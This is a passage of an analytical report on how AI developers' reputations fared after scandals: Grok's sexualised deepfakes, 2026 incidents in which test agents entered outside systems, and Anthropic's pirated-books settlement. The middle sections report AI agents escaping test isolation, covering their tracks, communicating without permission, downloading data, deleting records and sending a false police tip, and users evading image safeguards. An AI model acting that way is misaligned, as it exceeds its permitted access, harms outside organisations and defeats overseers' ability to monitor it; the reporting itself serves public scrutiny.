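Both critics worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, and both accused xAI mainly of falling below the industry's normal standards. By contrast, sixty British politicians accused Google that year of breaking the Seoul commitments, after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. xAI had signed the same commitments, so critics could have accused it of breaking a promise too. Perhaps people make that accusation only against companies they think of as making promises. The sample is tiny, though, and campaigners may have chosen Google because it is bigger.

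### The sexualised images

X made Grok's image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025. By the end of the month, people were replying to photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results publicly. Some users asked for transparent clothing, sexual poses or bruises.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X had sued over earlier research, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle's claim that there were at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images is stronger than the estimate supports. Libnanews' *Grok* points out that the total is not a judicial count and that nobody has classified each image under criminal law.

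xAI and X blamed the users. In early January X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. xAI answered journalists with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". On January 14 Musk said he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok.

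X and xAI restricted Grok's image generation in stages. On January 9 X stopped the Grok account from posting generated images for users who didn't pay, although anyone could still use other versions of the tool. Virginia's attorney general later argued that limiting the feature to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14 xAI said it would stop X users from editing real people into revealing clothing, but reporters soon found ways to do it. By March xAI had also limited image generation on its own website and app to subscribers. In October CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

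In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards (Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice*, 2026). It also sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of such tools (Gantert's *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026).

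By November, xAI's tone had softened. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said automated systems checked every prompt and image, but it still blamed "bad actors". In the airline experiment, blaming customers did less damage when the company also showed empathy. Nobody has tested whether the same was true for xAI.

Critics blame xAI's own choices. Virginia alleges that xAI published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and informing it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

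### Official action by country

The table gives the main official responses to the images and their latest known status.

| Place | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on January 10, 2026 | Restored access on February 1 |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 11 | Restored access on January 23 |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on January 16 | Lifted the block on January 21 |
| United Kingdom | Media regulator opened an investigation of X on January 12; data protection regulator opened one of X and xAI on February 3 | Both undecided in October |
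| European Union | Commission opened an investigation of X in January | Undecided on December 3 |
| Ireland | Data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February; police investigated individual images | 244 police investigations by March 3; no data protection decision known |
| France | Prosecutors added the images to an existing criminal case and searched X's Paris offices on February 3 | Investigating judges took charge in May |
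| Canada | Privacy commissioner investigated Grok | Found a breach of privacy law in June |
| Japan | Government asked X for improvements on January 9 | Its AI law contains no penalties |
| United States | California opened an investigation on January 14; 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23; Baltimore sued in March; Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 | No ruling on the two states' claims |

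By early December, none of the regulators in the table had announced a fine over the images. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, before the image scandal peaked, but that was for misleading verification badges and poor access to data. The Commission accepted X's proposed fixes in July 2026 (Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026).

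The British investigations show why the process is slow. In its October update, the media regulator Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must give X a provisional view and a chance to reply before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. But it persuaded the company to stop British users from making pornography there and to restrict sexually explicit conversations with Grok's companion chatbots.

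The other British case concerns the use of people's personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office said it would examine the companies' legal grounds for using the data, their design choices and Grok's safeguards, among other matters (ICO, 2026). According to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026), the regulator had been reviewing xAI alongside ten other AI developers but suspended that work because of the formal investigation, which was still open on October 31.

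In France, the risk is criminal and extends to Musk himself. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that he did not attend a summons on April 20 and that prosecutors then asked judges to place him, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. That status can precede a trial but is not a finding of guilt. In late August, a deputy prosecutor was still calling for formal investigation in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

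Some governments also changed the law. On February 6 it became an offence in the UK to create or request intimate images of people without their consent (SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok*, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudifier" tools, a response to the Grok images, took effect in early December. The Commission then asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. xAI's scandal therefore brought regulatory scrutiny to its competitors as well.

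Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia wants up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). Oregon's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, also over assurances about safety. The two Oregon suits allow an unusually close comparison because the same official brought similar charges against a company founded on a promise to benefit humanity and one that advertised a "spicy mode". At least for this official, a deception charge doesn't require strong safety branding, though the alleged harms were different.

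### What continued

xAI kept winning business. On July 14, 2025, six days after the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Wired* reported that the agency that handles federal purchasing had dropped Grok from a planned deal after the posts, and that the White House then told it to restore xAI. The agency announced an agreement that September.

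xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, 2026, at the height of the image scandal. Six days later the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and the business now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Meanwhile, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over limits it wanted to keep.

The scandals may still have hurt xAI. Investors and officials had probably made most of their decisions before the images spread, and xAI may have lost deals that never became public. Its net trust also fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026. Evidence on users is thinner. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, which is too early to show whether people left.

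Controversy might even have helped commercially. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake scandal to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites, but no court has tested that suspicion.

### Expectations, severity and politics

xAI may have been resilient because people expected little from it. A customer who buys a chatbot because it has fewer limits has no reason to feel betrayed when it says something offensive. The quick return to business after July 2025 fits this explanation. The response to the images fits less well, because three governments blocked Grok within about a week, and xAI's low reputation evidently did not prevent that. The same images from Claude might still have caused even more anger.

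A poor record can also increase blame, as it did in Klein and Dawar's study. xAI's advertising made it harder for the company to blame bad luck, and Virginia's attorney general made this point by calling weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Grok is therefore a poor baseline, because xAI largely avoids the charge of hypocrisy but has a bad reputation.

The two episodes are comparable because the owner and the brand stayed the same while the harm changed. Hateful text led to one court order and one complaint to the Commission, while sexual images of identifiable people, some of them children, led to blocks, criminal inquiries and new laws. This is the best evidence that severe harm to identifiable victims matters more than reputation. It agrees with Nardella and colleagues' finding that companies with poor records lost reputation for harming vulnerable people even without a court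 ruling.

But other things changed too. The images came second, so officials may have lost patience. Authorities had firmer grounds to act, because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, while much hateful speech is legal in the United States. Scale probably also mattered. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Unlike Grok, those chatbots did not post the results on a social network, and no government blocked them.

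The remaining explanation is Musk's politics. Both state attorneys general who sued in November are Democrats. In October France's foreign minister accused Musk of organising mass online harassment of European leaders, according to Enikos' *Γαλλία*. The French case began with allegations about X's algorithms and later expanded to cover the images. Political support may also have protected xAI, as the White House's intervention over the purchasing deal suggests. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on Europe to relax its platform rules, which could slow a decision against X.

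Politics is a poor explanation for the early blocks. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had no obvious quarrel with Musk, and all three restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company added or promised safeguards, which is consistent with the images being their main concern. The 35 attorneys general who wrote in January were too many to all be Democrats. The Commission has not singled X out for the largest fines either. It has fined the online retailers Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the same law, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reported.

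The Commission's questions to Google and Meta may lead to a better test. If the Commission finds that either company's own tools made similar images on a similar scale, it would be judging the same harm at developers with different reputations and owners. Similar treatment would support the severity explanation, while a much harsher decision against X would suggest that politics or X's poor record played a part. Ofcom's reasoning and the size of any fine could be compared with its decisions on other platforms in the same way.

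Polling could help separate the effects on public opinion. Morning Consult's daily figures would show whether trust in xAI fell mainly after the July posts, after the January images, or when Musk was in the news for political reasons. A breakdown by party would help, because a fall in January among people of all parties would be hard to blame on his politics. To test whether low expectations reduce anger, researchers could ask people how careful they think xAI is, have them read about the images, and check whether those who expected least are the least angry.

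## Four developers and one kind of incident: AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

The lawsuits over teenagers and the Grok scandals involved different products and different harms, which makes the reactions hard to compare. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI agents under test had left their test settings and entered other organisations' systems. These nearly identical incidents offer the closest available comparison between developers with different reputations. Safety frameworks also cover this kind of danger, so Anthropic could hardly say that the failure lay outside its promises. If AI developers do suffer a hypocrisy penalty, it should have appeared in the reactions to these incidents.

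Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, because members of Congress wrote to those two about their incidents, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed to investigate both. Meta and Google appear mainly where officials addressed several companies at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible and had done it during a cybersecurity test, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The news led Anthropic to search its test records. On July 30, it described its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it disclosed a fourth case that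 its first search had missed.

The table combines Anthropic's reports with two other sources on OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* also covers METR's 91-page report on OpenAI, and Casar (2026) is a Democratic Texas congressman's letter to Anthropic.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: first three incidents | Anthropic: fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
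| When it happened | By mid-July 2026 | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
| When it became public | July 16 (OpenAI named itself on July 21) | July 30 | September 9 |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review it began on July 23 | Anthropic, in August, while gathering records for METR |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face | Three unnamed organisations; one incident reached 15 outside systems | Outside parties that Anthropic did not name |
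| Scale | About 700 agents acting together | Six test runs, with one agent in each | One test run with one agent |
| Explanation | The models broke out of an isolated test | A mistake left the test connected to the internet | The same kind of mistake |
| Remedy | Isolated one model, held back its largest planned training run, published a full report on August 26 | Paused cyber tests and some training, set new rules for outside testers | Searched 481 million records, gave METR wide access |

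Neither OpenAI's case nor Anthropic's was clearly worse. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents often tried to cover their tracks. According to Casar, one OpenAI team saw the agents communicating without permission in late May, but the company did not escalate the matter. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but its agents entered several organisations' systems, and nobody noticed the January case for about seven months. In July Anthropic described the worst case as access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In September it added that the same model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

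Both companies slowed some of their work. On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gave neither company much credit, noting that both had paused some work "but neither is stopping".

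Anthropic's August post also described precautions from before it discovered the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These precautions are an example of the insurance strategy, but Anthropic also admitted that its checks were under strain by spring because it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. A critic could use that admission to argue that the company knew about the danger.

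### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude that the test had no internet connection, and it argued that the models had therefore mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also contrasted its case with OpenAI's, saying that it had found the incidents itself, that its models had not broken out of anything, and that its newest model had stopped after concluding that its target was real.

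Casar and other House Democrats questioned this in a letter dated August 10 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own finding that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. They asked why the company trusted Claude's written reasoning this time, and whether it had run any other tests. Publishing safety research gives a company's critics better questions to ask, and the Raine family's lawyers had used OpenAI's system card in much the same way.

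Anthropic then changed its position in stages. On August 31 it conceded two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. In the September assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried them most, kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model, which Anthropic had praised in July for stopping, continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

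Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later included the letter in a list of the company's failings, which Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, and noted that Anthropic had walked it back. The statement was defensible on a narrow reading, since the September assessment found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned task. But the statement left out the two alignment problems, and a member of Congress who read only that sentence might have thought that Claude had behaved well. In the terms of the hypocrisy research, the statement is closer to a false signal than to a broken promise.

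Casar and Amodei weighed Anthropic's record very differently. On September 2, Casar replied to Anthropic's August letter to him, calling it insufficient. He said the company had failed to answer most of his questions fully, and he saw nothing in the letter to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Amodei, replying to Calvin, accepted that Anthropic could have handled its letter to Congress better. But he said the company had made sacrifices for safety. It had kept its most capable models from general release between February and June, he said, and its strict biological safeguards had become a selling point for its competitors. He argued that these and other sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's list.

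Amodei was asking for the credit that a company would get under the insurance theory. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's sacrifices had been large, though he thought other considerations had forced it to make several of them. Both he and Calvin follow the company closely, and their reactions dealt most directly with whether its conduct matched its image.

### Press coverage in the first week

Coverage from eight outlets gives a rough idea of how the press treated Anthropic in the week after its July 30 disclosure. The outlets are Axios, the Washington Examiner, PBS News, the Philadelphia Inquirer, Daily Sabah, Nairametrics, Straight Arrow News and Common Dreams. This is a convenience sample, and some of the outlets ran news agency copy, so these are not eight independent judgements.

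PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* and Nairametrics' *Anthropic reveals its AI models hacked three organisations during cybersecurity testing* all used "hacked", while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) used the slightly milder "compromised". The Washington Examiner published its story under two headlines, *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* and *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026). "Escapes" went further than Anthropic's account, in which no model had deliberately tried to get out. None of these headlines mentioned the company's reputation for safety.

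Still, the reports described OpenAI more harshly. In their opening paragraphs, PBS News, Daily Sabah and the Washington Examiner all called OpenAI's agents "rogue" but not Anthropic's. Daily Sabah contrasted Anthropic's mistake with an OpenAI agent that had broken out by itself. The incidents did differ in this way, and Anthropic had drawn the same contrast in its own report, so the difference in wording may not reflect leniency towards Anthropic. Common Dreams used the hacks to illustrate the general problem of controlling AI, and criticised the Trump administration and Congress for rejecting meaningful limits.

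The tone of OpenAI's disclosure also drew criticism. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow News that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Some experts suggested to the press that the publicity OpenAI received had given Anthropic an opportunity to admit its own mistakes.

The distinction between the companies soon faded. On August 11, a syndicated Reuters report in Business Standard, *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, described both companies' agents as rogue. Anthropic had not yet changed its explanation. But a week earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the mistake Anthropic blamed in July could not explain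 this case.

### Congress and other officials

House Democrats sent similar letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10, with 29 signatories on the first and 22 on the second, according to Business Standard. Both groups wanted hearings, and the group writing to Anthropic asked about possible negligence. The difference of seven signatures is at most weak evidence of leniency towards Anthropic. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause the development of new models. Amodei had already signed an open letter in favour of managing the pace of AI development, but Sanders made no exception for Anthropic.

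Casar's September rebukes of the two companies were also nearly identical. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he told both that their answers were insufficient and that they were not treating the incidents with "the seriousness required". He compared Anthropic unfavorably with OpenAI, its main rival, on openness, which Anthropic has long presented as a strength. OpenAI had published a full technical report, and he asked Anthropic to commit to one of comparable depth. The contrast was partly due to timing, because OpenAI published its report two days after Anthropic answered him. Casar did not accuse Anthropic of betraying its founding claims in either of his letters to the company.

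The evidence from other official action is mixed. Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI, which is consistent with leniency toward Anthropic, but the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covered the industry. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz describes two bipartisan bills that House members introduced on July 23. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over certain powerful AI systems, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had not disclosed anything by then, but either bill could also apply to it.

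The Trump administration said very little about either company in August. It responded more firmly in October, after Anthropic reported further incidents on outside websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent police a false tip about a murder, and other agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reported that a new federal office for AI called this unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. The administration also told AI companies to notify victims and resolve such incidents.

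OpenAI had disclosed something similar in September, when it said its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach. The sharper response in October may not mean that Anthropic was treated more harshly, since the federal office was new and a false tip in a murder case is more alarming than an unexpected visit to a statistics site.

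Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council on October 5. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed in late September to appear, while the other three agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not appear despite a subpoena. On this occasion Anthropic was no more willing to testify than OpenAI or Google, and less willing than Meta. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, complained that none of the four companies that testified could put a number on the risk of catastrophe.

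### Customers, investors and specialists

Neither company's shares were trading yet, so there is no daily record of how investors reacted. Customers' reactions are also hard to see. On September 2, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported Anthropic's response to the incidents along with a new business service that monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data. Anthropic may have planned the service anyway, and the launch doesn't show whether any customer left.

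Specialists kept ranking Anthropic above OpenAI. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, published in October, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's efforts to build a safety culture showed in its technical staff, while OpenAI's cultural problems "clearly run deeper". But he judged Anthropic's culture inadequate too. He welcomed the companies' reports on misbehaving models, though he thought they revealed serious problems. For him at least, Anthropic's earlier record still helped its reputation after four hacking incidents, but it did not stop him from criticising the company.

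### Allowing for severity, timing and disclosure

Differences in severity probably explain much of why Anthropic's press coverage was milder. Hundreds of coordinated agents that hide their tracks make a more frightening story than a single agent in a badly configured test. However, there were more victims in Anthropic's case, and by September the company's own analysis had undermined its claim that the models had simply been mistaken.

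Because OpenAI disclosed first, reporters could contrast the two companies in Anthropic's favour. But it also meant that Anthropic's incidents were the second sign of an industry-wide problem, and that Anthropic had begun looking only after a rival's failure became public. Casar emphasised that Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement.

If audiences reward honesty, self-disclosure should have helped Anthropic. The two affected organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything, so the company could perhaps have kept quiet. Instead it published its findings, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in its first sentence that the hacks had gone "undetected". A later OpenAI incident suggests that silence can also hurt a developer. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and CNA reminded readers that the company chose not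 to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

Uneven disclosure also distorts the comparison. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI systems' hacking abilities, told Reuters he suspected that other leading companies had incidents they had not detected or disclosed. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of records will find more failures than one that does not search. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, warned that rules that punish reporting could lead companies to hide their vulnerabilities.

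Overall, Anthropic's treatment was close to OpenAI's. Reporters were somewhat milder toward Anthropic for about a week, while Casar was somewhat harsher about its openness. OpenAI's agents had behaved more alarmingly as a group, and Anthropic had come forward before its victims noticed, so equal treatment from Congress may have been a little harsh on Anthropic. But the congressional evidence is mainly letters led by one Democrat's office. The two companies may also have been treated similarly because goodwill and disappointment toward Anthropic cancelled each other out.

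### Whether goodwill ran out

Shiu and Yang's share price study suggested that goodwill fades after repeated bad events. If so, reactions to Anthropic should have worsened between July and the autumn, and the press did become less patient. After the August 31 post, TechSpot described the company's "mea culpa" as "classic corpo-speak" and said its models had gone rogue, a term that several outlets had used only for OpenAI in July. When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, CBS News presented it as part of a series, with the headline *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

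But Anthropic had also withdrawn its July explanation by then, and a company that has to correct itself would probably meet more scepticism even without further incidents. In the same week as the fourth disclosure, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who was leaving the industry, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported a broader reaction than earlier staff warnings had produced, including from some Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz. A reporter or politician who turned against Anthropic that week could have been responding to Coxon, the fourth incident or both.

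OpenAI had repeated incidents too, and the mood toward the whole industry was worsening. By late September Mother Jones was criticising the two companies together and reporting, citing an Axios story, that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed safeguards. Reactions to Anthropic would have to worsen faster than reactions to OpenAI to show that Anthropic had used up its goodwill. Anthropic did lose its early advantage among journalists. There is little sign that it had any goodwill to lose among members of Congress, who were asking about negligence only eleven days after the first disclosure.

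METR's two investigations could provide a better test, because the same organisation would be judging both companies. However, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents, while METR had only partial access to OpenAI's data. METR might therefore find more at Anthropic because it could see more, so a harsher response to Anthropic would not necessarily be a hypocrisy penalty.

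## Scandals outside safety: copyright, contracts and customer data

AI developers also face scandals that have little to do with how safe their models are. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after downloading pirated books, and OpenAI withdrew contract terms that stopped former employees from criticising it. Most such scandals don't closely match what the company claimed to be good at. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, for example, had presented itself as especially careful about copyright or severance agreements.

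These scandals have little to do with safety, so a hypocrisy penalty should be close to zero if it comes only from broken safety claims. Goodwill toward a company's character should still soften the reaction, which makes these scandals a cleaner test of the insurance theory than the hacking incidents were. If a developer known for safety gets no milder a reaction than its rivals, it probably has little goodwill, or people are punishing it for a looser kind of hypocrisy than breaking a claim.

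### Who the company had been good to

The most relevant evidence comes from a study of 28,716 negative news events at 1,040 American companies from 2007 to 2018. The researchers matched critical news stories with KLD's ratings of each company's good conduct, and measured the abnormal share return from the day before each story to the day after. They distinguished primary stakeholders, such as customers, who directly affect how a company operates, from secondary stakeholders, such as local communities, whose connection is indirect. They measured care for the first group by product quality and innovation, and care for the second by community work and diversity. They also separated stories about products from stories about harm to communities or governments.

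On average, companies with better product records lost more. The coefficient was −0.0023 per point on the product rating, or about 0.23 percentage points of return if the researchers expressed returns as fractions, as is usual. The extra losses came from stories about communities or governments, where each point lowered returns by about 0.37 percentage points more than in stories about products. In stories about products, the product record made no statistically significant difference. Companies with better records on community work and diversity lost less, by about the same amount in both kinds of story.

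A simple hypocrisy theory predicts the reverse, that a company known for good products should suffer most when its products fail. The researchers explain their result with psychological research on skill and morality. People treat success as good evidence of skill, because an incompetent person can rarely fake it, so they forgive an occasional failure. But they treat one misdeed as strong evidence of bad character, because a dishonest person can easily behave well for a while. A good product record is therefore weak evidence of a company's morals, and customers who depend on the company may feel exposed when they learn how it treats others. The researchers inferred this from share prices and did not measure what anyone thought.

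The result is limited evidence about AI developers. The sample has about 28 events per company, so most were probably routine bad press rather than scandals. The study also measured companies' conduct, not their claims.

Godfrey and colleagues found that care for trading partners gave no protection. This result goes further, because such care did harm when the victims were outsiders. For an AI developer, the prediction again depends on whether people see safety work as a gift to society or as product quality. If they see it as a gift, it should soften the reaction in every case below. The table shows what to expect if they see it as product quality.

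| Case | Who complained | Expected effect of a reputation for a safe product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pirated books | Authors and publishers | Harsher reaction |
| Anthropic's data retention and undisclosed safeguards | Customers | Little or none |
| Anthropic's competition with partners | Business partners | Outside the study |
| OpenAI's Johansson-like voice | An actress with no tie to the company | Harsher reaction |
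| OpenAI's non-disparagement terms | Former employees | Outside the study |

Calling the authors outsiders is a judgement. Anthropic needed their books, so one could also call them suppliers whom it never paid.

### Anthropic's pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's conduct in his ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In early 2021 the co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site. Alsup wrote that the company could have bought books but preferred to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later grew wary of training on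 the pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept them. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, since Anthropic could have paid for those books. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users infringing copies.

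Anthropic's safety claims had no bearing on fair use, which depends on what a company did with a work. Alsup noted that the user's subjective intent doesn't settle the question. Motive would have mattered more at the damages trial set for December 2025, because the law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 works in the eventual settlement. Jurors could have heard the chief executive's remark about the "slog" alongside the company's description of its own character.

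The parties agreed on a settlement in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved it on July 20, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, four times the $750 that courts most commonly award, and destroy the pirated copies. It also stated that neither of the two large pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying and can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward.

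By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad publishing practices, reproduces a calculation of $3,127 per claimed work after fees and costs. Three appeals followed in August. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two came from law firms the judge had left out of the fee award. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reports that the authors' lawyers and Anthropic told the court in late October that they expected the first payments in the week of November 23.

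By then much of the authors' anger had moved to their publishers. By default, an author whose publishing contract is still in force splits the settlement money equally with the publisher, and several authors told Writer Beware's blogger on social media how much they resented this. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* described publishers claiming shares of the payments for books whose rights had gone back to the authors. A large payment can redirect blame whatever the payer's reputation, though the authors and publishers who opted out are still suing Anthropic.

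### How the press told the copyright story

News reports of the approval barely discussed Anthropic's character. None of the reports by The Indian Express (*US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*), HotHardware (*Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*), NDTV or Writer Beware contrasted the piracy with the company's safety claims. Two more outlets put the size of the payment in their headlines, Moon (2026) with *Judge approves Anthropic's record-breaking $1.5 billion settlement for AI copyright lawsuit* and TechSpot (2026) with *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*.

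Some reports described the offence differently from Alsup. The Associated Press (2026) said Anthropic would pay for using pirated books to train Claude, although Alsup had ruled that the training was lawful and objected to the pirated library. Readers could therefore think worse of Anthropic's training methods than the court did, but that has nothing to do with its safety branding.

These reports are a small convenience sample, and reporters covering a court's approval of a settlement have little reason to discuss hypocrisy. Commentators are more likely to. In the 2025 Blaze Media commentary *This Big Tech company promises safe AI for all*, the novelist Andrew Edwards contrasted Anthropic's "vocal commitment to safety and public good" with the piracy, the scanned books and a suit by Reddit over scraping. He understated the number of pirated books, giving thousands where the court counted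 more than seven million, and he presented the destruction of purchased books as wrongdoing although the judge had found the scanning lawful.

Edwards's complaint is looser: Anthropic is not as good as it says. He doesn't name any promise about copyright that it broke. He treats "safety" as a claim to general virtue, the kind of broad reading that Effron and colleagues describe among people who want to find a contradiction. Yet he also called Anthropic's commitment seemingly more genuine than its rivals' and credited it with publishing embarrassing results about its own models. The insurance theory predicts some of this credit, and it came from the only writer here who used the safety claim against Anthropic.

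### The same piracy at Meta

If safety branding made copyright scandals worse, companies without it should have faced a milder backlash for the same conduct. The Anthropic case was one of dozens that copyright owners have brought against technology companies, so there are many companies to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Meta have both argued that training on unlicensed works is legal.

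Meta is the closest match, since it too had downloaded books from Library Genesis. Thirteen authors sued it in the same federal court. On June 25, 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim. He said the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that his decision did not mean Meta's conduct was lawful. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies while downloading them.

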